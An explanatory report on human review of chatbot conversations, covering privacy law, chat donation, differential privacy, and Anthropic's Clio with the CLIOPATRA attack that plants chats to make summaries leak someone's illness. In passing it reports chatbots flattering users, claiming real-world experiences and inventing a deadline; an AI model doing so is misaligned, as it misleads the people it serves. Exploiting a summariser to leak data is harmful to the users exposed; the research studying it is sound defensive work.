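In what appears to be Couture's case, OpenAI has already argued that she consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy, which it says "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). OpenAI could make much the same argument about raters.

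That argument would be weaker there. In a 2024 case against Google, the federal appeals court that covers California held that judges must ask how an ordinary user, rather than a lawyer, would have understood the company's disclosures. An ordinary user might not take "third parties" to include raters. OpenAI's help page is more explicit about human access, but the court would want to know whether the passage was there when the two plaintiffs used ChatGPT and whether anything directed them to it. If they had seen a line like Gemini's every time they opened a chat, OpenAI would have a much stronger defence.

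### Can reading a chat count as wiretapping?

American lawyers often use wiretap laws in privacy cases. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that legislators passed these laws decades ago to protect telephone calls and electronic messages, and that lawyers are now using them against AI transcription services. Couture relies on the federal law and on California's. California's law is attractive partly because it allows $5,000 per violation even if the victim can't prove a financial loss. One violation for each of 100,000 Californians would come to $500 million.

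Wiretapping laws are poorly suited to human review. Federal law generally lets someone intercept a conversation if one party agrees, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or some other wrong. OpenAI can argue that it is a party, because users type their messages to its service. California's law is stricter. It requires everyone's consent for some kinds of eavesdropping and also covers companies that help an outsider listen in. But the rule lawyers most often use against websites applies to messages in transit, and a rater usually reads a stored copy later.

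Tracking code is a better fit, since it can send information to another company while the user is still typing or waiting for a reply. An AI notetaker that joins a meeting is also a better fit, because some participants may never have agreed to it. Otter.AI, which makes such a notetaker, faces a group of these claims in California under wiretap, biometric privacy and consumer protection laws. ZwillGen (2026), a law firm, warns that the legal theories in that case could also apply to other consumer products that train AI on users' data.

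Courts also disagree about whether an outside contractor is an eavesdropper. Some treat it as the company's tool, like a tape recorder. Others ask whether the contractor could use the data for its own purposes. Under the second approach, a contract that forbids a labelling firm from reusing chats would protect OpenAI as well as its users.

Two earlier cases accused OpenAI of wiretapping and hacking its users. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* says the claims are likely to fail.

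### Did OpenAI mislead its users?

Deception is a more natural basis for the September lawsuit. Under American consumer law, a company deceives people if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. The plaintiffs don't have to show that anyone intercepted a message. They could point to OpenAI's page on model training, which in the summer of 2026 explained the opt-out without mentioning human readers.

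OpenAI could reply that it described human access on another page and never promised that only machines would read chats. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could find such a promise, since an omission is easier to excuse than a false statement. They may also have to show that they lost money or property, as California's unfair competition law, for example, requires. A subscriber could claim that they wouldn't have paid for ChatGPT if they had known about the raters, but someone on the free plan can't make that claim.

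The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices without waiting for a user to sue. In February 2024, its staff warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to start sharing people's data with third parties, or using it to train AI, and to announce this only through a hidden change to their terms that also applies to data already collected. The warning was a blog post and doesn't bind a court, but the FTC had acted on the same principle in 2023, when it accused the genetic testing company Vitagene of changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data more widely, including data from people who had signed up under the old policy.

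Anthropic's change of terms in August 2025 avoided both problems that the FTC staff described. Existing users saw a pop-up, and the new terms applied to old chats only if users resumed them. The FTC could hardly call the change hidden, but it might still object if the pop-up steered users towards agreeing.

OpenAI's situation is different because the main complaint is that it told users too little from the start. If it added the passage on human access to its help page only in the autumn of 2026, the passage would not be evidence that users had agreed to human review of earlier chats, though it could inform them about review of later ones.

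### A chat about a relative's illness

Suppose the tenant asks ChatGPT how to arrange care for his mother, who has Parkinson's disease. He gives her name, describes her symptoms and says she lives with him in Leipzig. OpenAI's filter removes her name, and a labelling firm in the Philippines receives the chat for rating.

The tenant broke no privacy rule, because he was acting for his family. OpenAI is the controller for his data and his mother's. When he typed the message, OpenAI should have told him that such a firm might receive it, and the missing name doesn't change that duty. His mother's data is still personal as long as OpenAI can connect the chat to his account, because anyone who can identify him can easily identify her.

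In principle, OpenAI must inform his mother too. The GDPR normally gives a company up to a month to tell people that it got data about them from someone else, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. OpenAI would have a good argument for using this exception, since it would first have to identify everyone mentioned in its chats. It would then have to protect those people in other ways, such as by publishing the information it would have given them. A public page about people mentioned in chats would be a modest step, and Anthropic has already published a policy that covers people without an account.

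The legal ground is a bigger problem, because information about someone's Parkinson's disease is health data, so legitimate interests aren't enough. The tenant can give explicit consent for his own data, but he can't normally consent for an adult who is able to decide for herself. OpenAI could argue that the filter protects her and that the company has no interest in her illness. Those are reasons for a regulator to be lenient, but they don't clearly fit any of the exceptions. The safest solution would be to keep chats about health away from raters unless everyone concerned has agreed, which in practice would exclude most chats about relatives' health.

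For the transfer, OpenAI would need standard contractual clauses with the firm or with a company further up the chain.

If his mother found out, she could ask OpenAI for a copy of her data, object to its use or ask for its deletion. She could also complain to a regulator and claim compensation for distress if she could show that she had suffered it. If he had used Claude, she could write to Anthropic, which promises to answer European requests within a month, or three months if they are complex. Anthropic may ask her to prove who she is and can refuse if it has a lawful reason. It summarises the right to deletion as covering data "collected from you", which wouldn't include facts that her son typed. The GDPR has no such limit, so she could insist on the wider right.

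If the family lived in California, she would have much less protection. HIPAA, the best-known American health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them, but not a son who writes to a consumer chatbot. California's privacy law lets people ask a business to delete only information it collected from them, and OpenAI collected this information from her son. She would also struggle to claim that OpenAI had misled her, since she had never read anything it wrote. Her son could make that claim himself, but the compensation would cover his own losses, not the exposure of her illness.

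## Can companies learn from use without showing chats to outsiders?

Companies can learn a lot without showing chats to outsiders, though probably not everything. Software can count known faults in real chats and summarise what people use a model for, and raters can judge artificial prompts that resemble real ones. But someone has to check the software's results, and the most convincing check is for a person to read real conversations. The question also matters in Europe because a company there may have to show that human review is necessary.

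### Paying people for their chats

A company can ask people to share their chats knowingly. To collect WildChat, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to a chatbot, but visitors had to accept a data agreement and then confirm a second message before they could type. This was much clearer notice than ChatGPT's users get, but the chats were published, so anyone could read them. The operators of Chatbot Arena, the public website that LMSYS-Chat-1M came from, tried to remove every conversation with personal identifiers from another collection they published. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) still found at least a thousand sensitive passages in about 12,000 of the site's prompts.

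Newer studies pay people for their whole chat histories and don't always publish the chats. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A script on each donor's device removed names and contact details before the upload, so the researchers never received the details it caught. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), donors could also read and redact their logs before sharing them. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used their GDPR right of access to get copies of their chats, 138,000 in all.

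An AI company should be able to afford to pay people for donating their conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors gave an average of 162 conversations each, so collecting a million would take about 6,200 donors. At $20 per donor (an invented fee), that would cost $124,000, compared with the earlier estimate of $10 million to pay raters to read a million conversations.

A bigger problem is that donors aren't typical users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors all did paid odd jobs online, and two-thirds were men. *The Rise of AI Companions* found that single people, people with lower well-being and people who confided more in their chatbot were more likely to donate. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people completed an earlier study and donated their histories.

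Donors also can't consent on Mrs Keller's behalf, and they may lose control of what they gave. The consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) warned that the researchers couldn't delete a history later, because they kept no link between it and the donor. *AI-Assisted Submissions* contacted its 767 donors again without telling them that they had been chosen for their chats. The new consent form mentioned only a possible link to "prior research records".

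Donated chats can be useful even when they are old, as OpenAI's forecasts from WildChat showed. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used an AI judge to count instances of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in such forecasts. GPT-5.1's habit of using its browser as a calculator appeared in the WildChat forecasts at about the same rate as in real use.

The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. WildChat contains few such tasks. A later version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its daily volume and uses only conversations from before September 2024. A company that wanted good donated data would have to keep collecting it and check that it came from real people.

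### What Apple changed about Siri

After the press revealed that contractors were hearing private Siri recordings, Apple suspended the reviews and apologised (MacRumors, 2019). According to Apple's *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019), reviewers had been checking less than 0.2% of requests, for instance to see whether Siri had recognised the request correctly.

Apple announced that it would stop keeping Siri audio recordings by default and would use them for improvement only if users opted in. Only Apple employees would listen to the recordings, and they would try to delete any made by accident. The announcement shows that a large company was willing to accept both opt-in and in-house review. It doesn't show what Apple gave up by making the change, because grading hadn't yet resumed and Apple didn't say how many users it expected to opt in.

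Apple's rules are also a weaker precedent for text than for audio. Apple said it would continue to use computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri, and its employees-only rule mentions only audio. A typed chat is already a transcript, so an AI company that copied Apple's rules word for word could still keep and use everyone's chats. To give chats the same protection as audio, it would have to apply the opt-in and the employees-only rule to text.

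Keeping review in-house removes the risks of using labelling firms, such as extra copies, screenshots and subcontractors. But an employee may find it easier than a contractor to search users' accounts and work out who wrote a chat. If OpenAI hired Project Lily's hundreds of contractors as employees, just as many strangers would read chats. Asking users to opt in protects them more, because no person reads the chats of those who never agree, except perhaps for safety reviews.

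A company can also widen access later. In December 2025, Anthropic promised people who took part in its research interviews that only staff with a need to know could access their data. For sessions after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may also share the material with selected outside researchers or journalists if the choices participants make during the session allow it. It publishes separate terms for earlier and later participants, which is fairer than applying the new terms to everyone.

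### Prompts that raters make up

Invented prompts don't expose anyone's chats, but they leave out much of what real people type. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over several collections, it flagged 6% of users' messages in WildChat, 0.5% in the crowdsourced Open Assistant, and none in Dolly, which experts wrote. WildChat's free access may have attracted forbidden requests, which would exaggerate the difference between real and invented prompts.

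WildChat's prompts were also longer, averaging 296 tokens compared with 110 in Dolly and 33 in Open Assistant. But InstructGPT's customers typically wrote shorter prompts than its raters did. The lengths in WildChat vary enormously, so a minority of users who paste in very long texts probably raise the average. Someone making up a question about a deposit is unlikely to paste in four emails from a landlady first, but a chatbot has to handle such messages well.

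### AI graders that read real chats

A company can also use the original prompts but have AI models read them instead of people. In Sheahan (2026), *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, AI judges searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. The judges searched millions of conversations in several languages, from users whose settings allowed it.

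*WildFeedback* (2024) reports that a GPT model found only 48% of the cases in which users were dissatisfied, though it agreed with people about dissatisfaction almost as well as people agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.50 compared with 0.54). Sheahan tested newer models against human experts' labels and found that GPT-5 detected problems better than o3, and o3 better than o1. That test included some real chats, which people may have had to read.

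OpenAI's software can already do part of what Project Lily's raters do. The raters look for "claiming real-world experiences", which is also one of the 19 faults that Sheahan and Carroll's AI judge counts. Raters' scores can also show which of several replies sounds best, but OpenAI doesn't need a contractor to read the tenant's chat just to find out how often ChatGPT claims such experiences.

AI graders can also pass private details on to people. Sheahan's graders quoted the conversations to support their findings. She removed the quotations before publishing examples, but they remain visible to anyone at OpenAI who sees the original findings. To protect the tenant's privacy, the grader would have to report ChatGPT's invented deadline without quoting his message about the operation.

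### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. The result might be a trained model, a table of counts or a set of artificial prompts. Suppose a company has two datasets that are identical except that only one contains the tenant's prompt. A computation is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

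P(result in S with the prompt) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without the prompt) + δ

The same must hold with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means the two probabilities must be closer together. The number δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance.

Suppose a company trains a model without the tenant's prompt, then asks it for Mrs Keller's phone number, and the model gives the right number by luck once in 100,000 attempts. If ε is 2.91, training with the prompt can raise that to at most about 18 in 100,000, because e^2.91 is about 18. If ε is 5.98, the limit is about 395 in 100,000, or 0.4%. Yu and colleagues used both values, with a δ so small that it hardly changes these figures. The real increase may be much smaller.

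In ordinary training, each example pushes the model's weights in some direction. Differentially private training shortens any push that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the combined push. The noise hides whether any particular example was in the training data, but it makes learning harder. A smaller ε requires more noise.

Yu and colleagues' guarantee covers each prompt separately. If the tenant pastes Mrs Keller's number into thirty prompts, the combined ε can be up to thirty times as large, which is too large to offer useful protection. A company could set the limit for everything one user writes, but this would take more noise and still wouldn't fully protect Mrs Keller if several of her tenants wrote about her.

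Differential privacy limits what the finished model can reveal, but it doesn't stop raters from seeing private details, such as phone numbers, in the original prompts. A company could truthfully advertise differentially private training while hundreds of contractors read its users' chats. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest giving raters artificial prompts instead.

### Artificial prompts that imitate real ones

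Yu and colleagues used differentially private training to fine-tune a language model on 180,000 real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, then used the model to generate a million new prompts. Generating more prompts did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers anything produced from the finished model.

The artificial prompts didn't match the real ones closely enough, so the researchers sorted the artificial prompts into 1,000 groups by meaning. They counted how many real prompts were closest to each group, added random noise to the counts, and chose artificial prompts from the groups in roughly those proportions. The average group had 180 real prompts, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 made little difference. This step raised ε only from 5.94 to 5.98.

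They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on different sets of prompts, with GPT-3.5 Turbo writing the answers. GPT-4 compared each model's replies to 800 real prompts with those of a model trained on FLAN, the collection of academic tasks:

| Prompts used for training | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Real prompts, ordinary training** | No limit | 68.9% |
| **Artificial prompts, matched to the real ones** | 5.98 | 67.8% |
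| **Artificial prompts, matched, stricter privacy** | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| **Artificial prompts, not matched** | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| **Real prompts, differentially private training** | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| **FLAN** | No limit | 50% |

The matched artificial prompts lost only about one percentage point at the looser privacy setting and three at the stricter one. Differentially private training on the real prompts did worse, and it would still have shown those prompts to raters. Yu and colleagues suspect it did worse because it also has to protect the answers, which are usually much longer than the prompts.

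The experiment used no human raters. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4 judged the results, and a separate test of reinforcement learning used a ready-made reward model. In that test, artificial prompts worked about as well as real ones. Raters could probably also produce good preference data from artificial prompts, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this. They also used only English prompts and left out the chatbot's replies. To judge whether ChatGPT flattered someone over thirty messages, a rater would need an artificial conversation, which is harder to write convincingly than a prompt.

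Differential privacy also works poorly for rare requests. If only five real prompts fall into a group, noise with a standard deviation of 10 makes that group hard to tell from an empty one. The technique is designed to hide what only a few people wrote, but some of a model's least expected failures may occur in those conversations.

Later research has looked for methods that require less computation. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to the field, still recommends differentially private fine-tuning for the best quality when there is enough data and computing power. Other methods skip the fine-tuning. In *InvisibleInk* (2025), a model is given real documents, such as hospital discharge summaries, and writes a fake one. In *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025), the model predicts each token from several separate subsets of the private data,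 and software combines the predictions under a differential privacy rule. Research continued in 2026 with *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) and *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026).

### Anthropic's summaries of millions of chats

Companies also want to know what people use their models for. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out, and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, Claude reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. The tenant's chat might become "get a rental deposit back". Software then groups similar answers and discards groups with too few chats or accounts. Claude writes a short summary of each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see the summaries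 and the size of each group, but not the chats.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real chats, they found no private information in the final summaries. Processing 100,000 chats cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each, against the $10 estimated earlier for a rater.

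Clio sorts chats into categories but doesn't show which reply is better, so it can't replace preference data. However, it can find patterns that a rater would miss. Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam, which would have been hard to recognise from any single chat.

Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because differential privacy is difficult to apply to summaries in ordinary language. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system. Their attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted chats designed to be grouped with that person's chat and make the group's summary reveal their illness. Clio's minimum group size offers little protection if the attacker wrote nearly all the chats in the group. The attack revealed the illness in up to 65% of artificial medical chats, and its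 confident answers were almost always right.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) argues that such an attack is possible but extremely impractical. Suppose people have 250 million chats during the sampling period (an invented figure) and Anthropic draws 250,000. An attacker would have to plant about 50,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own chat would still be missing 999 times out of 1,000. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the system's privacy then depends on nobody planting enough chats, which they say malicious groups already do on a large scale. They would prefer a formal guarantee, such as the one in a system called Urania. The random sampling makes this a small risk for the tenant, certainly smaller than having a rater read his chat, but the risk would grow if a company sampled more chats.

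In 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study summaries of about 250,000 chats each. It also gave the summaries to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. They did link one group of chats to a popular open-source program, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover their kind of attack.

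Anthropic says in its appendix that the chats from Claude Code, its programming tool, came from people who had agreed to let their chats be used for model training. It mentions no such condition for ordinary Claude chats. People who refused may therefore still have had their chats summarised, although no researcher could read the chats themselves.

### Testing new models on old chats

OpenAI's simulated deployments go further than Clio, because an AI grader judges a new model's replies to old chats. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the company uses chats only from people who allow them to be used for model improvement, and publishes only overall results. The software that removes names can miss some, as it does in chats for raters, but a missed name does less harm if no person reads the text.

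The method can't measure faults that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. It also requires OpenAI to keep the chats on its servers, where an employee with enough access might open them.

Secure hardware could reduce that last risk. Some processors encrypt the memory a program is using, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program, which the user's device can check before sending a chat. If the program outputs only summaries or test scores, nobody at the company needs access to the original chat. However, engineers can't inspect the running program when something goes wrong. Users also have to trust the chip's maker and whoever inspected the program, and researchers have found ways around such protections. Secure hardware doesn't help with human rating, because a rater has to read the text.

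### Do people still need to read real chats?

Developers argue that some failures appear only in real use. Sheahan gives the example of a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the code deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. A rater who saw just the request and the code might have given the reply a high score.

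This is a strong argument for studying real conversations, but an AI judge found that failure. People read too slowly to be especially good at finding rare failures. If a fault occurs in one chat in ten million, 500 raters who together read five million random chats a year have about a 39% chance of seeing it in a given year. Software can search far more chats for the same money.

People are more useful for noticing when the software has misunderstood a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio's errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will report one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic removed one set of results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading summaries. The researchers had tested their questions on WildChat,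 where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's chats because people use Claude for different things.

A company could get a better set of test chats from its current users. After a conversation, the service could offer to pay the user for letting a person read that one chat. The tenant could accept for the chat about his pasta recipe and refuse for the one about his deposit, which is easier than predicting years in advance what he will want to keep private. The people who accept would differ from those who refuse, but the company could run the same AI graders on both sets of chats and measure the difference, much as OpenAI did with WildChat. If the tenant shared the chat about his deposit, software on his device could first remove Mrs Keller's name and number.
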